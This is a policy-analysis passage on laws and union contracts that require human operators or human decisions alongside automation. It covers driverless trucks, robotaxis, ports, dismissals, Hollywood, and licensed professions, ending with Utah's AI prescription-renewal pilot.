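Serious train accidents, like airline crashes, are too rare to show whether crew size has a modest effect on safety, but someone still has to set a rule. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled on a challenge by railroads to Arkansas laws that required firemen and other extra crew. It found the safety evidence conflicting and largely inconclusive, and left the choice to the state's legislators.

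The Eleventh Circuit's majority likewise left the choice to the FRA, quoting an earlier opinion that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". Waiting for enough one-person trains to crash to provide data would be dangerous, especially when some of them carry crude oil. But the same argument could justify ever larger crews. A third person would also sometimes notice a hazard or help after a derailment, and nobody has proved that three are no safer than two.

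A regulator can at least calculate how large the benefit would need to be. Suppose a rule keeps 10,000 conductors on trains at $120,000 each per year, or $1.2 billion in total, and the government values preventing a death at $13 million, roughly the Department of Transportation's figure in 2024. To cover its cost through prevented deaths alone, the rule would have to prevent about 92 a year, nearly twice the number killed at Lac-Mégantic. Counting prevented injuries, spills and delays, as well as the useful work conductors do, would lower that number. The FRA published no such comparison, and doing so would have made the rule harder to defend on economic grounds.

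The regulator can also study events that are more frequent than accidents. Locomotives automatically record speed and braking, and positive train control intervenes when an engineer is about to pass a stop signal. The regulator could compare how often these interventions occur with one-person and two-person crews on the same lines. Crews would not decide what to report, which was a weakness of the voluntary reports in the 1981 airline dispute. Railroads could begin the comparison on quiet lines without hazardous cargo, and also record how long crossings stay blocked.

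The 2024 rule requires railroads that run one-person trains under special approval to report safety data from those trains every year. There will be no data to report unless the FRA grants approvals. Railroads told the court that the "as safe or safer" standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", but the majority dismissed this as speculation. If the railroads are right, the next administration to reconsider the rule will have little more evidence than the FRA had in 2016.

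## Union demands for human operators and human decisions in AI rules

The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, want a rule requiring a human on board driverless trucks. Truck drivers usually work alone, so the rule would keep the only person in the truck. The union began asking for it while California still banned heavy driverless trucks. Other unions have since demanded humans in robotaxi control rooms, on container cranes, in dismissal decisions and in television writers' rooms. Some of these demands are based on safety, but others are openly about jobs, pay or fair treatment.

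### A safety operator in every heavy truck

California's AB 316 would have barred autonomous vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more from public roads "without a human safety operator physically present". The operator would have had to know how to drive the vehicle and shut it off, and to meet federal and state qualifications, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis for legislators, *AB 316* (2023). The Teamsters sponsored the bill, and highway safety advocates backed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reported that 105 of 120 legislators voted for the bill and six voted against it.

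The bill's supporters had no crash record for driverless trucks in California, because the state did not allow them, so they cited San Francisco's robotaxis, which had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who wrote the bill, told a Senate committee that trucks would be 76,000 pounds heavier and much faster, and that the state needed to collect data (Transport Topics' *Driverless Trucks Face Regulatory Opposition in California*). A stalled truck on a freeway is more dangerous than a stalled taxi on a side street. But tests with an operator on board could show only how often the operator had to step in, not how the truck would perform without one.

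The industry's evidence was no better. Jeff Farrah, who led the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, pointed to the more than 4,400 people who had died on California's roads in a year and called the bill a "preemptive technology ban" (Cannon (2023), in *California driverless truck ban heads to state Senate*). Most of those deaths did not involve heavy trucks, and Farrah's figure is not evidence that driverless trucks would have prevented the rest.

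Aguiar-Curry rejected the word "ban" because the bill let companies test and deploy the technology with an operator (Office of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry (2023)). She was legally right, but Farrah had a point about the commercial effect, because a company would have to pay for both the automation and a qualified driver. The automation might still save fuel or prevent crashes, but the company would lose the wage savings that attract most of the investment.

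The unions openly raised job losses as well as safety. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, called driverless trucks dangerous and estimated that they would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune (2023)). Teamsters officials counted about 200,000 commercial truck drivers in California, according to KQED. Both figures are upper limits on job losses, because reaching them would require replacing every driver, including those who unload goods or work on crowded city streets.

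Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2023, saying that existing regulation was sufficient. KQED reported that his business development office had warned the bill would drive companies out of the state. A year later he vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, noting in the Office of the Governor's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) that 35 other jurisdictions, including Arizona and Nevada, took a different approach. Their approach supports the worry about losing business to other states, but it is weak evidence of safety, because a state can permit driverless trucks before any have driven there.

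AB 2286 would also have required a report on how heavy autonomous vehicles affected public safety and employment, according to *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024) from CARB, the state's air regulator. Legislators could then have cited either effect as a reason to keep requiring a human operator.

Aguiar-Curry's next bill, AB 33, covered only commercial deliveries to homes and businesses but applied to vehicles of any weight. Its findings cited risks to road safety and drivers' livelihoods. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7 in May 2025, but a senator moved it to the inactive file that September (LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025)), and it was still there the following June.

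### Half a million test miles and a lawsuit

In April 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted its ban on heavy driverless vehicles. Under the new rules, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles in each testing phase, and the manufacturer must submit a structured argument that the truck and its operation are safe (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)).

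The DMV and the Teamsters both want a human in the truck at first, but they disagree about what should end the requirement. Under the DMV's rules, a manufacturer can end it by completing test miles and submitting a safety case. AB 33 would have kept it for deliveries until the legislature passed another law, giving the unions a second chance to block the change.

The Teamsters sued California in August 2026 over its plans to fast-track autonomous trucks. The state requires a full economic study of any regulation with costs or benefits above $50 million in its first year. The DMV skipped the study after estimating a cost of $5.8 million. The union puts the direct cost at almost $288 million, or $576 million with indirect costs, as Riquelmy reported in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

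The union's estimate includes money that truck companies would invest in California on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians, and some of that spending would create jobs. If the estimate is roughly right, the DMV should have done the study, but the estimate has no bearing on whether the trucks are safe. The union also objects that the DMV expected no job losses. The DMV may be right about the first year, when the trucks must still carry safety drivers, but its forecast is implausible in the long run because the technology's makers hope to save on drivers.

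The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, accused the union of using safety language "to conceal a labor protection argument" (R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026)). The accusation is unfair, because the union openly called self-driving trucks an "existential threat to the livelihoods" of its members when it announced the suit (Teamsters (2026)). R Street also claims that the suit does not ask for the missing study, but Riquelmy reports that the union wants the judge to declare the regulations major, which would make the study mandatory. R Street concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit, and it correctly notes that the union also wants the court to throw out the rules.

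Days after the suit, the DMV gave Aurora and Kodiak the first permits to test heavy trucks (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters were also looking to the governor's race, in which Xavier Becerra, then a candidate, had promised to reverse the rules if elected.

### What robotaxi crashes can tell a truck regulator

The strongest safety evidence for driverless vehicles comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The second figure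 is less certain because it is based on only a handful of Waymo crashes.

The authors all worked for Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the count. Differences this large would also be hard to produce by reclassifying a few accidents, as analysts on both sides did with airliners. But Waymo's employees still chose the comparison group. Abdel-Aty and Ding of the University of Central Florida, who published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, had no such stake. They matched about 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles and found that the automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse at dawn and dusk and in turns. Because they compared crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, their study cannot give an overall crash rate.

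Legislators often see raw crash counts rather than crash rates. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, reports 218 injury crashes and two fatal ones involving autonomous vehicles nationwide since 2021. Without the miles driven, these counts don't show whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

Even Waymo's results do not settle whether driverless trucks are safe. Its study excluded freeways, where heavy trucks do most of their driving. A loaded truck takes much longer to stop, so its sensors must identify hazards from farther away. A robotaxi that cannot handle a situation can often pull over to the curb, but a truck may have only a narrow shoulder beside fast traffic. Truck companies also use their own software and sensors, so Waymo's record on city streets is limited evidence of how their trucks will perform on highways.

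Operators also do useful work that has little to do with driving, and some of it may require getting out of the vehicle. A conductor walks back along a broken-down train, and federal rules require a truck driver to set out warning triangles within ten minutes of stopping on a highway. A truck with no one aboard cannot do this. In October 2025 federal regulators gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

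The Teamsters argue for human drivers by noting that a truck can be 16 times as heavy as a robotaxi. With speed included, an 80,000-pound truck at 65 miles per hour carries about 75 times the kinetic energy of a 5,000-pound car at 30. This is a good reason to demand stronger proof before removing the driver. But a truck weighs just as much with a human driver, so its weight isn't evidence of whether the computer or the driver would crash more often.

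California's 500,000 test miles are too few to show that driverless trucks are as safe as human-driven ones when it comes to fatal crashes. Suppose trucks with human drivers have 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, close to the recent American rate. A driverless truck that was exactly as dangerous would have less than a 1% chance of a fatal crash in 500,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that its trucks were no worse, a company would need about 176 million miles without a fatal crash. During testing, regulators therefore have to rely on smaller events, such as hard braking and system failures, which the DMV requires companies to report.

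This amount of driving is easier to achieve than the flying that single-pilot airliners would need. Five hundred trucks that each covered 100,000 miles a year would complete it in about three and a half years. California could keep operators on board while the data came from other states' highways. Its residents would avoid the early risk but would wait longer for any safety benefit.

### Seventy people and three thousand robotaxis

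Robotaxis have no driver, but remote assistants answer their requests for help, and technicians go out to move cars that are stuck. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among Waymo's cars. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) then sponsored SB 1246, by Senator Dave Cortese. Among other things, an early version required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five robotaxis at all times. The Assembly Committee on Transportation reported that Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If the ratio had applied to the whole fleet and every car had been on the road, Waymo would have needed 600 on duty. Filling the 530 extra posts around the clock would have taken more than 2,200 people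 working 40-hour weeks. The actual number would have been smaller, since some cars are idle or in other states.

The committee cited a study by Bogg and Birrell on how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. People did best with five, could handle up to nine for short periods, and did worse beyond that. With only three, they started mistaking normal driving for trouble and taking over unnecessarily. Another version of SB 1246 required one person for every three cars. By this evidence, that ratio could have made supervision worse while creating more jobs.

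The study supports a fixed ratio of staff to cars only if the staff's job is to watch cars continuously. Waymo's assistants mostly respond when a car needs help, so one person can cover many more cars on an ordinary day. But during a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at once. A company then needs reserve staff and phone lines, and a fixed ratio would be an expensive way to get them.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association opposed the ratio and asked legislators to first see how well a new DMV rule worked. That rule gives companies 30 seconds to answer emergency crews. The committee recommended dropping the ratio, partly because it expected better cars to make it obsolete soon. It also wrote that the research found higher ratios "still safe", which overstates the result, since the research only went up to nine cars, far short of 43.

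The bill Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, sets no ratio. From July 2028, companies must have enough staff and communications capacity to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, and must send a technician when emergency crews ask for one. They must also report response times every quarter, and the DMV will publish summaries for each company (GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026)). If 70 people are too few, that should be clear from the response times, and a future ratio could be based on that evidence.

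Two surviving clauses combine safety with job protection. The law requires remote drivers, who steer or brake a car from a distance, to be in the United States. Legislators justified this by citing the delay in long-distance communications, while SEIU argued that jobs created by machines that replace American drivers should stay in the country. The delay is a real hazard when someone is steering, but a border is a poor measure of it, since Tijuana is much closer to San Diego than Boston is. A limit on the delay itself would address the danger directly.

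An earlier version of the bill also let companies hire outside technicians only from firms that employed at least 50 of them. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) called this requirement "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure, since a small tow company might reach a stuck car sooner, but said it would "help spur employment". The final law kept the threshold but exempted tow operators with public contracts.

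Some of the bill's supporters wanted to protect drivers, but others were firefighters and highway patrol officers, who have to work around stalled cars. Its opponents included companies and the United Spinal Association, which represents people with spinal cord injuries. Some of the association's members cannot drive and could gain a great deal from robotaxis.

In 2025, Boston city councilors proposed barring robotaxis until the city had studied them and requiring a human safety operator in each one. An operator requirement would burden robotaxis more than trucks. A trucking company might still profit from automation that let its operator rest on a long trip, but a robotaxi company would have to pay an operator in each car, much like a taxi company, and also pay for more expensive equipment.

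Congress has considered moving in the opposite direction. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in 2025, would let highly automated trucks cross state lines with nobody on board. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare safety cases and would restrict what states can demand of automated vehicles. In August 2026 the American Trucking Associations backed a separate bill to keep vehicle safety rules uniform across states (Guthrie (2026), in *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*).

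Federal law already generally overrides conflicting state vehicle standards, while states license drivers. A rule about who must be in the vehicle, or who may steer it remotely, falls between the two. SB 1246 opens by declaring that licensing drivers and controlling traffic are traditional state powers, apparently in anticipation of a challenge.

### What dockworkers sold in 1960 and kept in 2025

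West Coast longshore workers had some of the most elaborate crew rules in American industry. Before 1960 the rules limited a sling load to 2,100 pounds, which offered some protection against accidents and against employers who pushed the pace. The rules also set the size of the gangs that worked a ship. In some cases they required longshore workers to unload and restack pallets that truck drivers had already stacked, which was featherbedding.

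In October 1960 their union, the ILWU, gave up most of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers bring in machines and reduce gangs. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and guarantee fully registered workers a minimum weekly income if machines took their work. Employers also promised not to lay off these workers, and the agreement still prohibited unsafe work and speedups. Partly registered workers, who were lower in the order for jobs, did not get the guarantee, so the least senior workers had the most to lose, as in the airlines' deals over the third pilot.

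Cargo grew so quickly that employers hardly needed to use the income guarantee. The agreement therefore shows how to buy out a work rule, but it gives little evidence of whether the guarantee would have held in a slump.

On the East and Gulf Coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024, and its members ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract raised wages by about 62% and kept a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers may add semi-automated cranes but, according to news reports, must add a union worker for each one.

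Neither union relied mainly on safety arguments. The ILA argued for protecting jobs, and President-elect Trump supported it in December 2024, saying the savings from automation were not worth the harm to American workers. The employers also made an economic argument, that ports needed the technology to move more cargo through limited space.

The ILWU's guarantee covered existing workers, whereas the ILA's crane rule preserves positions even after the workers in them retire. If each covered 1,000 workers and 4% of those remaining retired every year, the ILWU's guarantee would cover about 440 people after 20 years and eventually cost nothing, while the ILA's rule would still require 1,000. A guarantee for people compensates those who planned their lives around a job and lets the industry change when they leave. A guarantee for positions also benefits future workers and the union that will represent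 them, but shippers and their customers pay for it for as long as the contract lasts.

### Dismissal by software

Office and service workers seldom operate a vehicle or crane that a rule could require a human to run. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, announced a "workers first" program on AI in October 2025. It calls for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, disclosure, training, and a voice for workers while companies develop the technology. Most of these demands would give workers a say in how employers use AI, and very few would set staffing levels.

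California's SB 7, which the California Labor Federation sponsored in 2025, set out some of these demands in detail. The bill would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker or to deactivate a contractor's account. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine the system's output and gather other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's own work.

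The second requirement was more valuable because a manager who must collect other evidence at least has something to compare with the software's recommendation. A manager can satisfy a ban on decisions made solely by software just by clicking "approve." The wording still left a gap, because an employer could claim that the software had assisted a decision without being its primary basis.

SB 7 would have created few jobs for union members, since the reviewers would usually have been managers. Unions wanted it because it would make unfair dismissal harder. Employers opposed it because it would slow dismissals and create records that workers could use against them. The unions' concern is reasonable, since software that tracks deliveries or keystrokes can flag a worker for poor performance when the cause is an illness or a broken scanner. But the bill's supporters relied more on such examples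 than on any measured rate of wrongful dismissals.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He shared the concern about unfair decisions but objected that the bill's unfocused notice requirements would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. His objection largely did not address the case for human review. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026.

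The European Union went further for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Its 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must give their overseers the training and authority to override the system, and may not punish them for doing so. This last protection addresses a problem that SB 7 missed, which is that reviewers may stop disagreeing with the software if they risk a bad appraisal for it. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law.

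Some unions have asked for compensation instead. Hotel workers in Las Vegas won contracts in 2023 that pay $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. Employers can still automate under these contracts, but they share some of the savings with the workers they displace.

### Writers and actors

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. They worried that studios would use software to draft scripts and then hire writers to fix them for the lower rewrite fee. Under their new contract, AI output does not count as literary or source material, so it cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and they cannot force writers to use AI.

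Studios may still use the software, but they save less by doing so. The same contract generally requires a series that hires a writers' room to employ at least three writers for seasons of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for longer seasons. The writers had sought minimum staffing because rooms were shrinking, a trend that began before the new AI tools.

The 2023 actors' contract requires producers to get an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica of them, and to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. Producers also cannot count digital replicas of background actors toward the minimum number of human extras they must hire. Without that clause, a producer could have scanned a few extras once and used their replicas to meet the minimum in later crowd scenes.

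The unions argued about income, credit and control of a person's likeness, and did not have to prove that employing three writers was safer than employing two. The studios accepted the terms to end strikes. Viewers may care whether humans wrote a show, but a contract between a studio and a union is not designed to protect them.

### Where unions say "safety" and where they say "jobs"

The demands sort as follows by the form of the mandate and the main reason its supporters gave:

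| Demand | Form | Main reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in heavy trucks (AB 316, AB 2286) | Headcount and qualification | Safety, then jobs | Vetoed |
| Operator for deliveries (AB 33) | Headcount and qualification | Safety and jobs | Stalled |
| One remote worker per five robotaxis | Headcount | Safety | Removed from SB 1246 |
| Immediate response to stuck robotaxis | Task and outcome | Safety | Law |
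| Remote drivers in the United States | Qualification | Safety and jobs | Law |
| Worker for each new port crane | Headcount | Jobs | In contract |
| Human review of dismissals (SB 7) | Task | Fairness | Vetoed |
| Minimum size of writers' rooms | Headcount | Jobs and pay | In contract |
| Consent to digital replicas | Power to refuse | Pay and control | In contract |

Unions won headcount rules in contracts, where they could simply say they wanted the jobs, but not in Sacramento, where supporters defended the rules as safety measures. Nine demands are too few to prove a pattern, and one governor issued all the vetoes, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. An employer that agrees to hire a crane worker or a sixth writer gets labor peace in return and can calculate the price. A headcount law imposes its cost on people who get nothing back unless it makes them safer, so a union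 that goes to the legislature has to argue that it does.

The argument a group makes is weak evidence of its sincerity, because groups fit their arguments to their audience. The Teamsters cite highway deaths in a press release and would probably cite wages and job security in contract negotiations, and they could mean both. Driverless truck companies also have reason to vary their arguments, citing road deaths when they ask the state for permission and labor savings when they seek investment.

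## Licensed professions and rules that reserve decisions for humans

Crew rules require certain people to be aboard a machine, such as a train, while licensing laws prohibit anyone without a license from performing certain acts, such as prescribing a drug or advising someone on a lawsuit. Most licensing laws are much older than AI, but they can still keep software out of professional work. The main legal concern in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore's commentary on a Utah program in which AI renews prescriptions, is that the system is practicing medicine.

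Existing licensing laws put professions in a stronger position than most unions. The Teamsters need a new law to guarantee a driver in every truck. Doctors already have legal protection, and a company that wants its software to prescribe has to get the law changed or waived.

Licensing doesn't set the number of workers, however. A doctor can use software as a tool and sign as many decisions as time allows, so a profession could keep its legal monopoly while employing fewer people. Licensing does tie each decision to a named person, who can be sued or lose their license.

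### California's doctors and insurers' denials

Health insurers refuse to pay for care they judge medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, lets software approve care but allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny, delay or modify it on those grounds.

The California Medical Association (CMA) sponsored the bill, which in California means it proposed the bill and campaigned for it. *Health care coverage*, an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, names the CMA as sponsor, as does the CMA's own account (2024). The office of Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, reported no opposition to the bill as it moved to the Assembly.

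Becker was partly responding to a California Nurses Association figure that insurers deny about 26% of claims, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). That figure covers all denials, whether or not software played a part. Anna Yap, an emergency physician who testified for the CMA, had a better argument. She pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates AI models doctors use to develop treatments, but insurers' tools do not face the same scrutiny (Mountain View Voice).

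The best-known example of careless automated denials comes from Cigna, a large insurer. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A rule that a doctor must make the decision would not have prevented this, because doctors were already signing the denials. California law already barred any individual without a suitable license from denying care as unnecessary. SB 1120 extended the bar to software and required insurers' tools to consider the patient's own medical history, but it set no minimum time for a review.

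The law would not give most CMA members reviewing jobs, since insurers hire the reviewers. But members benefit if it leads to fewer denials, because a denial can reduce a practice's income and create hours of paperwork. Patients also want fewer wrongful denials, although everyone's premiums pay for unnecessary care. Senator Josh Becker's office said in *Becker Announces the "Honoring Physician Decisions Act"*, which announced a later bill with the same sponsor, that SB 1120 "gave doctors the final say", though those doctors can still be employed by the insurer.

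### Illinois therapists

The Illinois law on AI therapy came from social workers. *NASW-IL Initiative HB 1806 Passes IL Senate Unanimously* (2025), a notice from the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, calls the bill the chapter's initiative and urges readers to become members.

The original version of a 2025 Illinois bill prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducted it (Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806*). Under the version enacted that August, therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, record keeping and analyzing anonymized data (Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First in the Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*). They may not let it make treatment decisions by itself. They also may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even under supervision, so on this point the law goes further than a human-in-the-loop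 mandate. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

The Illinois chapter's campaign cited a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and a Google chatbot that told a user to "please die" (NASW-Illinois). These are good reasons to worry about chatbots, but a law about therapy services might not have applied to either the first, a companion app, or the second, a general assistant, because neither company was selling therapy.

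There was also some evidence in favor of AI therapy. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a chatbot called Therabot or went on a waiting list. The chatbot's users improved significantly more. Researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, and a waiting list is much easier to outperform than a human therapist. But many people who want therapy are on a waiting list or can't afford it, so for them the comparison is realistic.

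The social workers also wanted protection from human competitors. On their campaign page, they warned that without the bill "unlicensed individuals will keep practicing therapy without oversight". The chapter's legislative director called the law "a win for both public protection and professional integrity" in a press release from the state's licensing department (IDFPR (2025)). People who might have used a cheap therapy app had no association to speak for them, and both chambers passed the bill unanimously. This fits Stigler's expectation that an occupation serving the whole public will meet little organized opposition.

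### Nurses' ratios and titles

Nurses' unions have sought minimum staffing rules as well as licensing rules. The California Nurses Association sponsored a 1999 law that limits how many patients a hospital can assign to each nurse, now five on an ordinary medical or surgical ward. Even if software halves the time nurses spend on charts, a hospital can't give each nurse more patients than the law allows. Hospitals objected to the cost and the difficulty of finding enough nurses.

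Research on nurse-to-patient ratios is mixed. Aiken and colleagues (2010) compared hospitals in three states and estimated that matching California's ratios would have meant 13.9% fewer surgical deaths in New Jersey and 10.6% fewer in Pennsylvania, though they could not fully separate the effect of staffing from other differences between hospitals. Cook and colleagues (2012) followed California hospitals before and after the mandate. Hospitals that had been below the minimum hired more nurses, but the patient outcomes measured did not clearly improve. McHugh and colleagues (2021) studied a similar mandate in Queensland, Australia, and found fewer deaths. They also estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost. On balance, the evidence for nurse ratios is better than the evidence for a third pilot, partly because hospital deaths are common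 enough for researchers to compare death rates.

Unions also want to reserve the title "nurse" for humans. In 2024 the startup Hippocratic AI was marketing software agents for patient calls at about $9 an hour, far below a nurse's wage. Oregon's HB 2748, passed in 2025 with the Oregon Nurses Association's support, bars any nonhuman entity from using titles such as "registered nurse". Its author, Representative Travis Nelson, is a nurse. California's AB 489 of the same year, sponsored by the California Medical Association and SEIU's state council, forbids AI products from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care.

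Laws against posing as a licensed professional, such as a nurse, protect very few jobs because a company can offer the same service under another name. They also require less evidence to justify than a staffing ratio does, because complying with them costs an honest company almost nothing.

### Lawyers and unauthorized practice

Every American state restricts the practice of law, usually without defining it precisely. State supreme courts generally have final authority over the definition, and lawyer-run bar associations often help with enforcement. In January 2023 Joshua Browder, founder of DoNotPay, planned to have an AI system tell a defendant through an earpiece what to say in traffic court. He dropped the plan, saying that state bars had threatened prosecution.

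The bars had not tested DoNotPay's product, but their suspicion was reasonable because the company had not tested it adequately either. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. However, the FTC applied an ordinary rule against unsupported advertising, which did not require anyone to hire a lawyer.

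Lawyers may use AI in their own work, but the American Bar Association advised in 2024 that they remain responsible for the work's accuracy. In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The profession argues for licensing partly because it makes clear who can be punished for such errors, but in this case the threat of punishment hadn't made the lawyers check that the cases were real.

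The argument against these restrictions is mostly about access. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For many of these people, the alternative to legal software is no advice. A tool could therefore help many people without matching a good lawyer, though bad advice can still do harm, since a tenant who follows it may miss a deadline.

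### Utah's prescription trial

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary waivers of state rules, known as a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there for $4 each. The service covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, but no controlled substances. Patients can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed. The software checks the patient's identity and pharmacy records, asks about side effects and other drugs, and passes difficult cases to a doctor.

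In Utah, doctors review the first 250 renewal requests that Doctronic's software handles in each group of drugs before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterward. The software then works alone, subject to spot checks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the state's licensing division not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals. It also protects providers whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber". Their oversight is purely nominal, since they may never have considered the prescriptions that carry their names.

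The state's medical licensing board learned of the program after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started taking another drug that interacts with the one being refilled. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)).

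The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that doctors were still approving every renewal and reminded the board that its role was advisory. The department also denied having any financial interest in the outcome. The state and the board later set up a joint working group.

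Other medical bodies mostly sided with the board. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), said that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk (Fortune (2026)). The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, asked the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose model bills would license AI medical services, attributed such resistance to "economic interests" and fears about jobs. The institute's founder also cofounded Palantir, an AI software company, so economic interests could also influence the institute's proposals. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no professional stake in prescribing, also backed the suspension.

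The board overstated its case by claiming that every refill needs a reassessment. In its proposal, Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and cites a 2024 AMA article on how doctors can save two hours a day by authorizing a year of refills at once. If that is acceptable practice, a questionnaire every 90 days might catch some problems that doctors now miss.

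Doctors who authorize a year of refills have usually seen the patient's blood tests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found no evidence in public documents that Doctronic's system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. The software can refer a difficult case to a doctor only if it has the information that makes the case difficult.

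The early results are encouraging but limited. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed 91% of the time (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Overall, at least one doctor approved the renewal 97% of the time, so the second doctor approved about two-thirds of the renewals the first had questioned. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

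By the end of September, Doctronic's AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Both reviewing doctors had disagreed with it on safety grounds in 13 cases. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even if 600 renewals had gone out with no doctor checking them, the absence of adverse events would be compatible with a harm rate as high as one in 200. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, so the record is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. Nobody has published how often ordinary doctors' offices make the same mistakes, which would be the most useful comparison. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also acknowledged, in a status report after about three months, that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

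The least settled issue is who is responsible for a wrong renewal. When a family doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient knows whom to complain to. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' right to sue. However, Jaiswal and colleagues report that the company's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that any doctor-patient relationship exists. The state could fix much of this by refusing waivers to companies with such terms, without again requiring a doctor to approve every renewal.

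Utah went further in October 2026, when it approved software from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

### Machines that diagnose alone

Medical bodies have not opposed every autonomous system. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images. In its main trial, which enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the system correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild diabetic eye disease and 91% of those without it.

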